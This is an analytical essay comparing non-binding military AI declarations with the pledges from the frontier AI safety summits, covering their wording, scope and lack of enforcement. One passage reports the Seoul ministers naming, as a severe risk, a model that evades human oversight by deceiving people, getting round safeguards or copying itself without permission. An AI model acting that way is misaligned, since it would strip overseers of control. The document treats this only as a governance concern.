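# Military AI declarations and frontier AI summit commitments compared

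## The two sets of declarations and how non-binding commitments are compared

Since February 2023, governments have made two separate series of non-binding promises about artificial intelligence. The military track consists of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and invited others to join, and the closing documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The frontier track concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It began in November 2023 with a summit at Bletchley Park in England and includes pledges by companies as well as governments. None of the texts is a treaty, so their effect depends largely on whether anyone checked that the promises were kept and whether any of them became law.

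### Timeline, February 2023 to December 2026

- 15–16 February 2023, military: The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where 57 states endorse a Call to Action, by the count in Javadi and Onderco's *What does global military AI governance need?* (2024).
- 16 February 2023, military: The United States launches the Political Declaration on the summit's last day.
- 1 November 2023, frontier: The AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park, and the UK government (2023) announces that 28 countries and the European Union have agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.
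- 1 November 2023, military: US Vice President Kamala Harris, in London, announces 31 new endorsers of the Political Declaration.
- 19–20 March 2024, military: The US State Department hosts the first plenary meeting of the endorsing states, 54 of them according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).
- 21 May 2024, frontier: Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agree to the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government (2024) republished.
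- 21 May 2024, frontier: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
- 22 May 2024, frontier: Ministers close the Seoul summit with a statement of their own.
- September 2024, military: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit in Seoul.
- 24 December 2024, United Nations: The General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI in the military domain.
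- 10–11 February 2025, frontier: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 26 August 2025, United Nations: The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, both for non-military AI only.
- February 2026, military: Spain hosts the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, five months later than planned.
- February 2026, frontier: India hosts the next summit of the Bletchley series in New Delhi.
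- 21 November 2026, United Nations: A conference on conventional weapons ends without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva.

The two entries for 1 November 2023 both come from Vice President Harris's trip to Britain to give a speech on AI and attend the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the new endorsers of the Political Declaration alongside a new US AI Safety Institute and a virtual hackathon against AI-driven phone fraud. The day was important for the military declaration because no state besides the United States had publicly signed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think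 tank. Two weeks later, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), written for the Pentagon's news service.

Eleven countries, including the United States and Britain, appear on both of that day's lists, so their governments made both sets of promises in the same week. Even so, the Bletchley Declaration does not mention armed forces or weapons, and the Political Declaration does not mention frontier models.

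### Soft law, endorsement, frontier AI and autonomous weapons

Soft law means written commitments that states or companies accept without making them legally binding. Thuerer (2009), in *Soft Law*, places such texts between policy statements and law in the strict sense, and includes codes of conduct, non-binding agreements and resolutions of international organisations. Some scholars also call a binding treaty "soft" if it is very vague. That wider use causes confusion here because the most important distinction for these texts is between binding and non-binding.

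An endorsement is a public statement of support for a non-binding text. A treaty normally requires signature, ratification and entry into force, and a state that breaks it bears legal responsibility. A government can endorse a declaration without these steps and later change its mind without breaching a treaty duty. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, state explicitly that the US text, which Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop, neither adds to nor alters the endorsers' legal obligations. Existing law still applies, so an army that uses AI in war must obey international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies may fight, whatever its government has endorsed.

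Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, written for the 2023 summit, defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because "today's" changes meaning over time, the promises now apply to a different set of systems, although nobody has amended them. The models that counted as frontier in November 2023 are far behind the frontier of December 2026. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, where it could cause comparable harm, while the companies' pledges cover only general-purpose models and systems.

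*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives a common description of an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, and their disputes over wording affect which weapons would be covered. India, Japan and Singapore want a definition that requires all three functions, because they fear that without "identify" the talks would cover guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the scope too much. States also disagree over "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word. Most states would drop it, and some warn that keeping it would create a loophole for weapons that injure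 people or destroy objects without killing anyone.

Military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that the Political Declaration also covers software that advises commanders, merges intelligence data, runs payroll or helps choose officers for promotion.

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty regime that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest, whereas a declaration needs only the states that want to join. Impatience with this process was one motive for working outside the CCW. The United States has also long resisted outright bans, and CNAS reads the Political Declaration as an attempt to shape the debate around "responsible use" instead.

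### Obligation, precision and delegation

The term "non-binding" covers texts that differ a good deal. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a much-used article in international relations, distinguishes commitments on three scales. Obligation is how far the text legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how far a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, may interpret, apply or monitor the commitment.

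The table illustrates each scale with an invented promise to test AI-guided drones. In each row, only one aspect of the promise becomes more demanding from left to right.

| Scale | Soft | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "We support the testing of AI drones." | "We shall endeavour to test AI drones, as our circumstances allow." | "Each party shall test its AI drones." |
| Precision | "Each party shall test its AI drones appropriately." | "Each party shall test its AI drones before deployment." | "Each party shall fly 1,000 test missions before deployment and ground any model that picks a wrong target more than twice." |
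| Delegation | "Each party shall judge its own test results." | "Each party shall send its test results to a secretariat, which publishes them." | "Each party shall admit inspectors, and a court may order it to ground a drone." |

Many treaties sit in the middle of the obligation row. In the UN climate convention, for instance, governments promised to limit emissions, but only after considering their own national priorities. Most arms control agreements let a party leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. These are still legal commitments, so if a state breaks one, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and in some cases take proportionate countermeasures. If a government breaks a non-binding promise, the others can only complain and apply political pressure.

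Precision matters more in international norms than in domestic law. A national legislature can forbid reckless driving and leave the courts to decide, case by case, what "reckless" means. Few international norms have a court to interpret them, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, a vague norm is usually interpreted by those whose conduct it should restrain. A word like "appropriate" in a declaration therefore leaves them a lot of discretion. But a precise norm can be less strict than a vague one. In Abbott and colleagues' example, drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly", while a limit of 55 changes nothing for them.

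Delegation ranges from providing only a forum for negotiation, through monitoring and publicity, to giving courts the power to make binding decisions. A non-binding text can include some of the weaker forms. For example, states can agree to let an outside body collect reports on a voluntary promise without making the promise law. Courts almost never have real authority over a non-binding commitment.

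The scales can vary independently, so unusual combinations are possible. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

Commitments can also harden, meaning that a non-binding promise becomes a legally enforceable rule. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an explicitly aspirational text. States later wrote much of its substance into a binding covenant on civil and political rights. A treaty can gain strength on the other scales too. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted a binding but general convention in 1985, added precise rules in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then developed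 a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. These examples do not establish that soft law generally hardens over time. Abbott and colleagues take no position on that, and they mention counterexamples, such as the whaling regime, where the level of legalization stayed roughly constant.

By design, a high score on the measure also does not show that anyone obeys the rule or that the rule requires much. A company might fully follow a voluntary pledge while a state ignores a treaty. Comparing the two sets of declarations therefore requires examining what the signatories did as well as the legal form of what they signed.

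Both sets of declarations initially impose little or no legal obligation. The US government described the Political Declaration as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, describes what the companies accepted at Seoul as "voluntary commitments". At the outset, the texts differ mostly in precision and in whatever small amount of delegation they contain. Their routes to binding law would probably differ too. States normally bind one another by treaty, which requires each state's consent, whereas a parliament can bind a company by statute without the company's consent.

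### Why civilian and military AI have separate texts

Governments have divided AI by use rather than by technology, because the same general-purpose model can summarise a patient's records or an intelligence file. Both the UN and the EU have written this division into their texts.

The UN addresses military and non-military AI in separate resolutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to report yearly on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and a Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and others. The preamble of that resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), describes the resolution and the activities of both bodies as "limited to the non-military domain". The preamble of a resolution the Assembly adopted eight months earlier, *Artificial intelligence in the military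 domain and its implications* (2024), states that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

The UN also divides military AI between two processes. The 2024 resolution came out of the First Committee, which handles disarmament. In it, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already covered those. States therefore discuss frontier models, targeting aids and autonomous drones in three separate UN processes.

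The Assembly gave no reason for the split in either resolution. Institutional habit is probably part of the reason, since disarmament has its own committees and diplomats. Some governments probably also found a scientific panel easier to accept once it could not examine their armed forces.

The EU did explain why it excluded military AI from its AI Act, the main binding law on AI in Europe. Under Article 2(3) as adopted in 2024, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an introductory paragraph that guides the reading of the law, legislators relied on the EU treaty's provision on national security, which leaves that subject to the member states, and on the special character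 of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, including Article 2, but purely military AI remains outside it.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exception, so a developer that sells the same system to both hospitals and armies is still subject to the Act. But according to DATUREX's *Recital 24*, if an army adopts a system that was marketed for civilian purposes, that military use falls outside the Act. The Act also has an exception for national security, which Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, says is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. A police force and an intelligence service might run the same software on similar data, but the Act would cover only the police force's use.

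## What the military declarations ask of states

The two-page *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the November 2023 version that other states endorsed, lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take on military AI. Six more firmly worded pledges follow, under which the endorsing states "will" implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they do so, and continue their discussions.

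In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, Steene and Jenks expect endorsers to act on the declaration even though it adds no legal obligations. They read measure A as requiring governments to ensure that their armed forces adopt the measures in practice. This may not have required much of the United States and its allies. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the declaration as an international version of existing Pentagon and NATO principles.

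### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" so that their forces use AI consistently with international law. A legal review checks whether a weapon would break the laws of war. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already carry one out for every new weapon, a point made in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Measure B is broader than that duty because it applies to all military AI, including software that is not a weapon. It is also weaker, because legal review is only one example of an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks would also count training in the law of armed conflict or a procedure for reporting violations.

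Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The measure includes weapons but doesn't list other applications, so each government decides whether, for example, software that ranks intelligence reports qualifies. The measure does not cover use, which Steene and Jenks say falls under other measures. Their example of good practice is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which generally requires senior officials to review these weapons before development and again before fielding.

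Measure D calls for "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". According to Steene and Jenks, the drafters included "unintended" because armies want some biases. For instance, an army short of air defence officers or linguists might want its promotion software to favour them. The drafters wrote "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias. Neither word gives an army a way to measure bias or a level at which it should stop using a system.

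Measures E and G concern the people who work with AI. Under Measure E, relevant personnel should take "appropriate care". Under the more specific Measure G, anyone who uses or approves the use of a military AI system should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without much thought. Each state decides how much training is enough.

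Under measure F, a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks add that the measure does not require a state to give anyone outside its defence establishment the same access. It therefore gives other governments, journalists and members of parliament no right to that access.

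Under Measures H and I, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should test it within those uses throughout its life. For example, testing how often a program recognises tanks in desert footage would not show how it performs in a city. General-purpose models are a harder case because an analyst can give the same model a new kind of task every day, though an army could presumably define a permitted use for each deployment. Steene and Jenks say that how much testing is "appropriate" depends on the consequences of failure. Systems that continue to learn after deployment also need checks that their critical safety features still work.

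Measure J covers safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The safeguard can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which can react much faster than a human monitor.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version consisted of twelve practices, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Most of the later changes loosened the text.

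| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Principles | "adopt, publish, and implement principles" | "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Legal compliance | "effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Human judgment | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
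| Auditing | "auditable" methods, data and documents | "auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Switching off | A required design feature | One example of a safeguard |
| Exports | A subject for further discussion | No mention |

The nuclear sentence was the most significant deletion. France, Britain and the United States had already made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The sentence was also one of the few parts of the February text that came close to a rule, because it named a specific decision and who must control it. CNAS urged the United States to seek consensus on the deleted nuclear norms, which suggests that the sentence was an obstacle to wider support, though it is unclear for which states.

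The change to the deactivation provision could matter for real weapons. Under the February version, designers should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems, so a missile that nobody can recall after launch would arguably have failed it. Under the November version, the missile's owner could rely on other safeguards.

Other changes strengthened the declaration. The February preamble, quoted in the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), required only that the use of AI in armed conflict comply with international humanitarian law. The November version required military use of AI to comply with all applicable international law. It also added a mention of automation bias and a request that states consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. It replaced the duty to publish principles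 with a pledge to release information about implementation, which could reveal more if governments took it seriously.

The looser wording probably helped persuade states to endorse the November version. But the United States also worked on the declaration with allies and partners, which may have mattered as much as any single deletion.

### From the Call to Action to the Pathways to Action

The three REAIM texts have a wider audience than the Political Declaration. They invite companies, universities and civil society, as well as governments, to support them. This is partly why they contain few instructions that only armed forces could follow.

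The REAIM (2023) Call to Action, produced in The Hague, has 25 points, and the first 16 mostly describe the situation. The signatories recognise that AI has benefits and risks, and admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" its implications. They warn that an army that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind, while one that adopts it too early may cause inadvertent harm. They come closest to a promise about conduct when they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The most concrete request invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, which a government could satisfy with almost any strategy paper. A Reuters report, published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, called the text "modest" and cited critics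 who said it did not address AI-guided drones.

The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) produced in Seoul, is more specific about what needs attention, listing AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people should stay appropriately involved, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also restores, almost word for word, the nuclear sentence that had disappeared from the Political Declaration ten months earlier.

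On implementation, however, the Blueprint's endorsers mainly committed to "engaging in further discussions" about rigorous testing, national oversight and accountability frameworks. They did not commit to test or oversee anything. They also encouraged states to develop legal review procedures, but RSIS doubts that many could do so quickly, since only a few countries have the capacity to review new weapons at all and AI is harder to assess than a physical weapon such as a missile. RSIS also criticises the Blueprint for providing no implementation guidance, oversight institution or funding.

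The Pathways to Action, which REAIM produced in A Coruña in February 2026, was meant to turn these principles into practice. Four of its recommendations are more precise than anything in the earlier REAIM texts:

- States should "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle" of a system. After a strike on the wrong building, such records could show investigators what the software recommended, which data it used and who approved the attack.
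- The records should include mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them.
- Each state should have a national focal point, for instance a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate between departments and with other countries.
- States should consider crisis-communication arrangements. If a drone malfunctioned and flew towards a foreign warship, for example, its owner could use such a channel to explain that no attack was under way.

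The military declarations do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an outside body to receive the report. An army could therefore log every failure without showing the records to anyone outside its own staff.

The Pathways is also firmer than the Blueprint on legal review and testing. It asks states to "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, in line with their existing obligations, whereas the Blueprint only encouraged them to develop review procedures. The Pathways also recommends writing test requirements into procurement rules and linking each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. This wording closely follows a submission to the UN, France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, which likewise calls for requirements proportionate to a system's benefits and risks.

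One paragraph overlaps with the subject of the frontier summits. In the copy published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, the list of potential risks includes advances in AI that "may outpace assurance methods", up to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The text includes no recommendation for what an army should do if that happens.

### What the qualifying phrases leave open

The Pathways "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to act on all of their recommendations, so even those worded as orders, such as "maintain audit trails", are invitations. Many of the recommendations contain a further qualification.

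The phrase "where consistent with national security" applies to sharing information about national policies, legal reviews and risk assessments. Each government decides what its security allows. Since almost any detail about how an army reviews its weapons could help an adversary, a government could withhold nearly everything and still act consistently with the text. Visits to facilities are subject to a similar condition and must also be "feasible".

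Some of the most useful recommendations are only to "consider" a measure, such as risk assessments before deployment, digital forensics or a crisis channel. A defence ministry that discussed a crisis channel and rejected it would still have followed the recommendation. The recommendation on legal reviews does not include the word "consider", so a state that never carried them out would clearly be ignoring it.

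"Encourage" is weaker still. The text encourages "the designation of a national focal point", so a government could circulate the suggestion among its departments and appoint nobody, though outsiders could easily check whether it had appointed someone. The word "appropriate", frequent in all of these texts, lets each army judge for itself how much testing, care and human involvement is enough.

### What the Pathways left out

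The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an expert body linked to the summits, published its recommendations in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The endorsers of the Pathways took note of the report, but according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the Pathways include only two of the report's five core recommendations.

| Core recommendation of the Global Commission | In the Pathways? |
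|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Yes |
| Agree a binding rule on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Establish a permanent dialogue mechanism | No |
| Develop a central network of experts | No |

The two recommendations that were kept were the easiest to accept, because states had already said much the same in the Blueprint. The other three would have required a treaty or a lasting institution. RSIS attributes the absence of the dialogue mechanism and the expert network to cost, since states are wary of new bodies they would have to fund. The endorsers called on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, but the summit ended with no indication of whether there would be another.

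RSIS says the nuclear omission occurred because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they use them. It notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks or abstained. That is a good reason why the treaty the commission wanted could not be achieved. Michael Horowitz, a member of the commission, also argued for a binding instrument at an event described in *Responsible by Design*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

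That explanation accounts less well for why the Pathways has no sentence on nuclear weapons. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint, which contained one, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders publicly agreed that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. So at least some nuclear powers accepted non-binding statements on the subject. By 2026, states had twice added the sentence to the military declarations and later dropped it.

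The Pathways also drops the Blueprint's reference to human control over the use of force. It instead says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This principle is useful for software that recommends targets to an officer, but less so for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

### The Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons

France obtained a more direct statement about AI-enabled weapons at the AI Action Summit, which focused on civilian AI. On 11 February 2025, participants adopted the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, which Bruun and colleagues list among the international initiatives on military AI. Fewer states supported it than supported the summit's main closing statement. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the United States and Britain signed neither.

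According to France's submission to the UN, the central pledge is that supporters will not authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. France argues that an operator or commander needs to exercise judgement to follow humanitarian law, for instance by rejecting a machine's output when it is wrong.

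Unlike the other military texts, which mostly describe careful ways to build and use AI, the Paris pledge rules something out. Its scope depends on the word "completely" in the phrase "completely outside human control". If an officer chooses an area and a time period, and a drone then picks its own targets there, the weapon is arguably not completely outside human control. A government that wanted to keep such drones could probably support the declaration.

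### Obligation, precision and delegation compared

On obligation, the five texts differ only in the strength of their political language. On precision and delegation the differences are somewhat larger.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | No legal duty; endorsers "will implement" the measures | Low to moderate | Almost none; talks among endorsers |
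| Call to Action (2023) | No legal duty; mostly invitations | Very low | None |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | No legal duty; some commitments to talk | Low | Almost none; further dialogue |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | No legal duty; invitations | Low to moderate | None |
| Paris weapons declaration (2025) | No legal duty; a pledge not to authorise | Moderate, on one point | None |

The Political Declaration has the firmest general language, because endorsers say they will carry out all ten measures. The Pathways is more detailed in places but asks for less commitment, so the REAIM texts became more precise over three years without committing states more firmly. The Paris declaration is the most precise about a single decision, but it does not cover testing, training or records.

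Even the better texts are not very precise. Measure I of the Political Declaration is too general to show how many test flights a drone needs or what error rate should ground it. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since the declaration covers both payroll software and missiles, but it could have set a few minimum requirements for weapons alone.

All five texts are weakest on delegation. None has a secretariat to collect reports, or an inspector or court to interpret its terms. The Political Declaration provides only for continued discussions among the endorsers. An endorser that suspected another of skipping its tests could raise the matter at a meeting but would have no right to see the test records.

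## What the frontier AI summits asked of states and companies

The worry behind the frontier summits, unlike the military ones, was that a general-purpose model might become dangerous before anyone understood what it could do. Governments first promised to study the problem. In May 2024 sixteen companies went further by promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which is still the firmest commitment from these summits.

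### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments at Bletchley Park feared that people would deliberately misuse frontier models, and that a model might act in ways its developers did not intend and could not control. In the text published by the UK government, they were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

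The governments agreed to modest steps to address the risks of frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and update it as models improved. Each country would develop its own policies, which could include safety tests, research and more openness from companies. Governments would work together on these policies "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches might differ. They also supported an international research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

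A country could roughly meet its commitments by funding some research, writing a policy paper and sending a minister to the next summit. No government promised to test a model, pass a law or stop a release. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that a government could later cite against strict rules.

Companies did not sign the declaration. The governments wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

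### What leaders and ministers agreed in Seoul

In the Seoul Declaration, leaders name innovation, inclusivity and safety as related goals. Its most practical part is an annex on AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test models and study their risks. The leaders want these institutes to form an international network. In the copy published by the Australian Government, the steps they "may" take include sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and designing tests together. The leaders also "note" the companies' pledges from the same day but do not promise to check them.

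The ministers who met the next day were more specific. In their statement they named two capabilities that could pose severe risks:

- A model could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

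The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A mitigation is any measure that reduces a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model capable of guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent could be above such a threshold even if its developer has trained it to refuse, because the threshold concerns what the model could do without that safeguard. Governments and developers would then have to ask whether the safeguard was good enough.

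The plan was tentative. Ministers had only the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, but only those that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording excludes a model that a company uses only internally, even if it is more capable than anything on sale. The passages on thresholds do not have this limit.

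### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

In AGORA's copy, the companies' pledges are eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately open about it.

Outcome 1, on managing risk, contains most of the substance. In paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Assessments should consider how people might use or misuse the model and how well its safeguards work.

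Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close its models are to them. A company might decide that a model reaches a threshold if it enables someone with basic biology training to produce a dangerous virus. Under the same paragraph, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company that simply promised to avoid "unacceptable danger" would fall short. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", so two companies could set very different ones.

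Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds. They could change how the model behaves or protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters.

Paragraph IV contains the promise that drew the most attention. Companies must set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out these commitments.

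Under paragraph VI of Outcome 2, which covers accountability inside the company, each company should assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five promises, and should keep its internal governance under review. The text gives no outside body the power to question or penalise a company.

Outcome 3 concerns openness. In paragraph VII, companies promise to tell the public how they implement the commitments, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk", which might apply to the exact questions testers used to get a model to give instructions for a weapon. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from releasing it would be out of proportion to the benefit for society. The company weighs the harm and benefit itself. It is unclear whether this proportionality test also applies to the first exception.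 If it doesn't, a company could withhold information even if publishing it would increase risk only slightly.

Companies should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company could meet this promise by stating that no outsiders take part.

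Only one commitment has a deadline. Companies were to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened just under nine months later. This commitment is in the opening paragraph, so the exceptions in paragraph VII do not obviously excuse a company from publishing a framework.

The opening also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. This is sensible in a young field, where early thresholds may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could probably move the threshold, as long as it did so openly.

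Besides the eight paragraphs, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices. They agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, and to publish their models' capabilities and limitations.

The commitments do not specify which risks count as severe, and the signatories did not all have the same risks in mind. The UK government collected their comments in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, listed disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed the pledges as a way to set "red lines" beyond which AI development would be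 unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that other observers criticised the pledges for being voluntary. The law firm replied that governments have long used voluntary commitments for new technologies, and that it mattered that Chinese and American companies had accepted the same text. The second point is stronger because no government could have imposed these rules on companies in both countries. But the companies still have no common standard, because each sets its own thresholds.

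### How Paris and New Delhi moved away from severe risk

The next two summits produced broader and vaguer texts, as the wording on danger shows.

| Text | The danger | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Understanding the risks is "especially urgent" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
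| Paris, 2025 | No severe risk among the six priorities | Make AI "safe", one of seven listed qualities |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |

France changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" because, according to Bruun and colleagues, the organisers wanted to look beyond frontier risks to the benefits of AI and its contribution to the UN's development goals. In the closing statement, participants set out six priorities: wider access, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Safety appears under the second, in the phrase "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds in time for this summit, but thresholds are not among the priorities.

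Some participants regretted that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to report on their Seoul pledges. The organisers also did not invite Bengio to present his international report on AI safety in the official programme, though he discussed it at side events. Long-standing critics of the focus on advanced AI were pleased that they could finally discuss the energy use of large models, bias, and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. These are real problems, and the summit could have addressed them without dropping the work on thresholds.

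The change went further in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". One passage closely resembles a sentence from the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

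The signatories also avoided obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration, and the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives instead of promising to carry them out. One of these initiatives is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. It might help a country that has no testing programme, but the declaration does not commit anyone to use it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), an AFP report, found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

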